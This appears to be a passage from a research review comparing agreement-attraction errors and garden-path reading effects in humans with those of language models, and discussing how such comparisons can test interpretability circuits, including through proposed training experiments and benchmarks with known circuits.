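A match is stronger evidence for a mechanism when other explanations make that match less likely. Suppose a researcher gives even odds to two mechanisms: the model follows the nearest noun, or it weights nouns by their place in the sentence structure. Both predict more errors when a singular subject is followed by a plural noun (SP) than by a singular one (SS), so finding this leaves the odds at 1:1. If structural weighting has an 80% chance of producing more errors from a middle noun than from a last noun, and the nearest-noun rule has only a 10% chance, finding that pattern moves the odds to 8:1 in favor of structural weighting.

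The main argument against using human errors as a test is that different systems can make the same errors for different reasons. This seems to have happened with Linzen and Leonard's networks and with the T5 model that Zacharopoulos and colleagues tested. The match between the Italian speakers and the LSTM is also ambiguous, because several theories of human memory could explain the speakers' errors.

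Counting matches doesn't solve this problem, because two models can have the same count and fail on different effects. Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, extended their earlier comparison to GPT-2. Of the nine effects they list, GPT-2 and the LSTMs trained only to predict words each reproduced five, but only three were the same. Only GPT-2 showed more attraction from the middle noun than from the last one, and only the LSTMs showed a larger effect at wrong verbs than at correct ones in sentences like "The musicians who the reviewer praise". Researchers also dispute whether people show one of the nine effects, attraction in grammatical sentences.

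A correct circuit may also come from a model that is unlike people, so humanlike errors are neither necessary nor sufficient for a circuit to be correct. The human error profile therefore can't be the standard for judging a circuit. The contrasts from human experiments can still be used as test cases, because the circuit's behavior on each one can be compared with the full model's.

### Diagnosing a mismatch

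When a circuit or model behaves differently from people, the cause may be in the circuit, the model, the measure or the human data. The table lists the main mismatches in attractor number, distance and structure. "Access to context" means a transformer's direct access to every earlier word, whereas a person would have to remember them.

| | Mismatch | Possible causes | Experiment that would separate them |
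|---|---|---|---|
| Number | The model and people show attraction in SP, but the circuit doesn't | incomplete circuit; unsuitable replacement activity | Add components found with pairs that differ only in the attractor. Separately, change the replacement activity. See which change restores attraction. |
| Number | Attraction is as large in PS as in SP | nearest-noun heuristic; verb frequency | Compare "is/are" with "admires/admire". If frequency is the cause, the difference between SP and PS changes with the verb. Then add a third noun. If the model uses the heuristic, its errors follow the last noun. |
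| Number | The model makes no errors in SP | unsuitable link between probability and behaviour; unlimited access to context | Measure the agreement gap. If it shrinks from SS to SP, the error count hid the attraction. If not, retrain the model with limited access to earlier words. |
| Distance | The last noun attracts more than the middle noun | incomplete circuit; nearest-noun heuristic | Run the full model. If only the circuit shows the pattern, the circuit is at fault. If both do, swap the two nouns' phrases and check whether errors follow whichever noun comes last. |
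| Distance | Attractors near the verb cause more errors in the model than in people | insecure human effect; nearest-noun heuristic | Test people on the same sentences with spoken completion. If they still differ from the model, add a noun after the attractor and check which noun the model follows. |
| Structure | The model shows no difference between prepositional phrases and relative clauses | insecure human effect; too few relative clauses in the training text | Test people on sentences matched for meaning. If they do show a difference, retrain the model with more relative clauses. |
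| Structure | A mismatching noun makes a correct verb easier ("The marine who the officers want") | unsuitable link; hard-to-predict verbs | Compare surprisal with the agreement gap, then repeat the test with "was/were". |
| Structure | The model handles deeper nesting than people | unlimited access to context; unequal practice | Limit the model's access to earlier words. Separately, give people and the model the same number of examples. |

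Some of these experiments require training a new model. A circuit found in the original may not exist in the new one, so the result explains why the original model's errors differ from people's but does not test the circuit.

In the 2024 study by Arehalli and Linzen, the last noun affected the LSTMs' errors much more than the middle noun did (regression coefficients of 0.79 and 0.29). In GPT-2, as in people, the middle noun had the larger effect (0.41 against 0.10). Both comparisons used the same human experiment, the same verbs ("is" and "are") and the same way of calculating errors, so an uncertain human effect or an unsuitable link can't easily explain why the models differ. Other possible explanations include architecture, size and training text, which all differed between the models. Training a small transformer on the LSTMs' text would help separate these explanations.

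A mismatch in structure also doesn't show that a model lacks information about structure. Arehalli and Linzen trained some LSTMs both to predict the next word and to label each word with a tag for how it combines with its neighbours. The extra training didn't make the networks more humanlike in either experiment on structure within the subject phrase. They then trained a simple classifier to read the same tags from a network that had learned only to predict words. The classifier was right 84.3% of the time, compared with at most 84.5% for the networks that had learned the tags directly. The ordinary networks therefore already contained this information, but it remains unclear how they use it when choosing a verb.

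### Errors copied from training text

Even a close match with people may only mean that the model copied the errors from its training text. Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that such copying could also explain why models from the same family made similar predictions. But models in a family usually share an architecture and a tokenizer as well as training text, so the similarity is weak evidence for copying.

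Researchers can test the hypothesis by counting agreement errors in the training text. A model that predicted text perfectly would give "are" the same share of the probability after an SP subject as its share in human writing. If writers used the wrong verb once in 100 such cases, the agreement gap would be 6.6 bits. In von der Malsburg and Padó's sentences with prepositional phrases, the average SP gap was 5.0 bits, which corresponds to an error rate of about 3%. If copying alone explained that gap, about 3% of comparable phrases in the training text would have the wrong verb. If a count found only 0.5%, most of the effect would have to have another cause. The count would have to exclude phrases such as "a lot of postcards", where the plural verb is correct.

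If a model usually prefers the wrong verb, it can't just be copying errors from its training text, unless most writers prefer that verb too. Arehalli and Linzen trained their LSTMs on Wikipedia and newspaper articles, and the networks routinely made errors on more than half of the trials with an attractor. Agreement errors are far rarer than that in edited text, so most of the attraction must come from how these networks generalise. The training curves in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* suggest one way this could happen. In those curves, attraction appears when models start to rely on the preceding word, perhaps because transformers learn how frequent single words are before they learn how frequent word pairs are. The pair "cabinets are" is correct in most sentences that contain it, so a model could learn to prefer it without ever seeing an agreement error.

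Copying is more plausible in large models trained on web text, whose error rates are low enough for writers' mistakes to account for them. A direct test would change the training text:

1. Use a parser to find sentences where the verb disagrees with its head noun but agrees with an attractor.
2. Correct the verb in those sentences. Deleting the sentences would also remove examples of complex subjects.
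3. Train several models on the original text and several on the corrected text, with the same architecture and the same set of random starting weights.
4. Compare how much the agreement gap shrinks from SS to SP in each group.

A third group of models could be trained on text with added errors that people seldom make, such as "The keys to the cabinet is". If models copy errors from their training text, this group should show more attraction in PS.

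The parser is the weak point, because it could itself mistake "cabinets" for the subject of "are" and miss the error. Researchers would need to check a sample by hand to estimate how many errors it missed. They should also write new test sentences, because the best-known examples appear in many linguistics articles and so probably in web text.

Existing comparisons between training texts can't replace this experiment. Arehalli and Linzen's networks showed the number asymmetry when trained on Wikipedia but not when trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles. However, the Wikipedia text was about 80 times as long, and the two texts also differ in style. Subjects with relative clauses appeared about twice as often per sentence in the newspaper text.

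If training on the corrected text did eliminate attraction, the original model would still need some components to produce the errors it had learned, and a circuit without them would be incomplete. But the model's resemblance to people would then show only that it had learned writers' habits, not whether it shares their memory limits.

### What shared behaviour leaves undecided

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which researchers can explain an information-processing system. Von der Malsburg and Padó use them to compare people with transformers:

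| Level | Question | People | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What task does the system perform? | predict upcoming words | predict upcoming words |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | on one common theory, cue-based retrieval from limited memory | attention over the whole context |
| Implementational | What physically carries out those steps? | the brain | computer hardware running the network |

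A circuit is mainly a claim about which algorithm the network uses, with a list of the parts that carry it out. Correct agreement is weak evidence for such a claim, since many algorithms can choose the right verb. Errors are more informative because two systems are less likely to share an unusual mistake just because both are good at the task.

When a language model and people make the same agreement errors, the match doesn't show which algorithm either one uses. A system that stores the subject's number incorrectly could make the same pattern of errors as one that retrieves the wrong noun. Researchers can intervene in a model to decide between these possibilities, but for people they have to rely on less direct evidence, such as what readers later misremember.

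Two systems can also use the same algorithm but make errors at different rates. In Marking and Morphing, an attractor weight of 1.39 gives a 14% error rate in SP. If another system used the same formula with a weight of 0.3, its SP error rate would be about 4%, compared with 3% in SS. A mismatch in the size of an effect is therefore weaker evidence of a different algorithm than a mismatch in its direction.

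### The dispute over garden-path sentences

The debate over what a mismatch means is most developed in work on garden-path sentences. In "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", someone fed the lamb to the girl. Most readers first assume that she did the feeding, so they slow down at "remained". Researchers measure the slowdown relative to a clearer version, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm".

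Huang and colleagues measured such slowdowns in 2,000 people using self-paced reading. They used ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then applied the same rate to the difficult sentences. For sentences like the example, people slowed down by 202 milliseconds at the word after "remained", while GPT-2's surprisal predicted a slowdown of about 7 milliseconds. A verb that didn't agree with its subject in number slowed people down by 57 milliseconds, about seven times as much as surprisal predicted.

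Huang and colleagues give two possible explanations. People's predictions may differ from those of language models, or reading difficulty may involve more than prediction, such as working out the sentence's structure again after a mistake. They conclude that next-word prediction is most likely insufficient on its own.

Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, tested whether prediction alone could explain these effects. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on garden-path sentences so that its surprisal would match human reading times better. They then tested it on sentences with different ambiguous verbs and different words at the point where the ambiguity is resolved. The table shows how much of the human slowdown the smallest GPT-2 captured at the word after "remained".

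| Sentence | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained calm | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | 15% | 73% |

Fine-tuning on only the first type also improved predictions for the others, raising the predicted slowdown from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds for the second type and from 18.1 to 48.9 for the third. The fine-tuned models also predicted reading times on ordinary text better than before. So a language model's surprisal can explain most of the effect, even though the surprisal of standard models doesn't.

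It is much harder to argue that people make the same predictions as the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning made GPT-2 worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 53 to 80 on one set of stories. If enough training on human data can make surprisal fit any reading times, a good fit is no evidence for surprisal theory. Yoshida and colleagues tried to find a limit by fine-tuning on relative clauses, whose difficulty many researchers attribute to memory. The best model captured only 22% of the slowdown at the verb. This suggests that the method can't fit everything, although they acknowledge that more or different training data might change the result. They propose making the theory easier to refute by restricting how researchers may train the model, or by requiring evidence that people represent the competing interpretations.

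Another approach is to change one suspected cause at a time. Language models might be less surprised than people because they can keep more interpretations of a sentence open. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) tested this with networks that build explicit sentence structures, limiting them to between 1 and 1,000 structures at once. Limits of roughly 2 to 10 increased the predicted slowdown, but it was still far too small. Even when the researchers allowed only the wrong interpretation, the network's surprise at "remained" was too low. The networks also predicted reading times on ordinary sentences better when they could keep more structures open. The number of interpretations therefore can't account for most of the mismatch, at least in these networks.

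The link between surprisal and reading time may be a larger part of the problem. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 readers and compared them with 409 sets of surprisal estimates. When readers continued forward from the word that resolved the ambiguity, they had spent 17 milliseconds longer on it, compared with the 12 milliseconds GPT-2 predicted. They were also 92% more likely to look back from that word, but the largest predicted increase was 8%.

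A different formula for converting surprisal into reading time wouldn't fix this. When a word had 12 to 15 bits of surprisal and readers looked back from the next word, they took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past that next word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences. No formula based on GPT-2's surprisal alone can give both figures. This study didn't include models fine-tuned on reading times, so it doesn't directly refute the existence proof.

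The dispute is another reason to compare the direction of agreement effects before their size, since reading times may include rereading or repair that surprisal doesn't measure. Fine-tuning a model on human agreement errors could make its pattern of errors more humanlike, but the match would no longer be an independent test. Yoshida and colleagues didn't examine what changed inside GPT-2. If fine-tuning altered the components that handle agreement, researchers would have to retest any circuit found in the original model.

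### Models with known circuits

To get ground truth, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, can produce such models for simple tasks. A researcher writes a short program, and Tracr converts it into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. The researcher can then run a circuit search on this transformer and count how many components the search missed and how many it wrongly included.

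Weights produced this way look quite different from those a model learns. Gupta and colleagues designed InterpBench, a collection of transformers published in 2024, to be more realistic. They train each transformer to follow a known program by swapping activity between inputs and rewarding the model when the planned components have the effects that the program specifies. They also train the remaining components to have no effect on the output. Makou and colleagues' two-route control is less exact because its models learned their own mechanisms.

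If a search method fails on InterpBench's models, researchers have good reason to distrust it elsewhere. Success on them is weaker evidence that the method will work on a natural model, where several routes may carry the same information and some components may compensate for others. InterpBench's training also suppresses influences from outside the planned circuit, and such influences could cause agreement errors in a natural model. A method could therefore recover every circuit in the benchmark and still miss the source of attraction in pythia-1b.

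Researchers would learn more by combining human contrasts with models whose circuits are known. They could build one model that adds up the grammatical numbers of the nouns and another that sometimes attends to the wrong noun, then adjust them until their error rates match in the SS, SP, PS and PP conditions. A second team, without knowing which model is which, would try to identify the mechanisms using longer subjects, different attractor positions and interventions. If it couldn't tell the models apart, similar evidence from an ordinary language model wouldn't be enough to choose between the same two explanations. Harder versions of the test could add a preference for common verb forms, or a backup mechanism that works only after an adverb.
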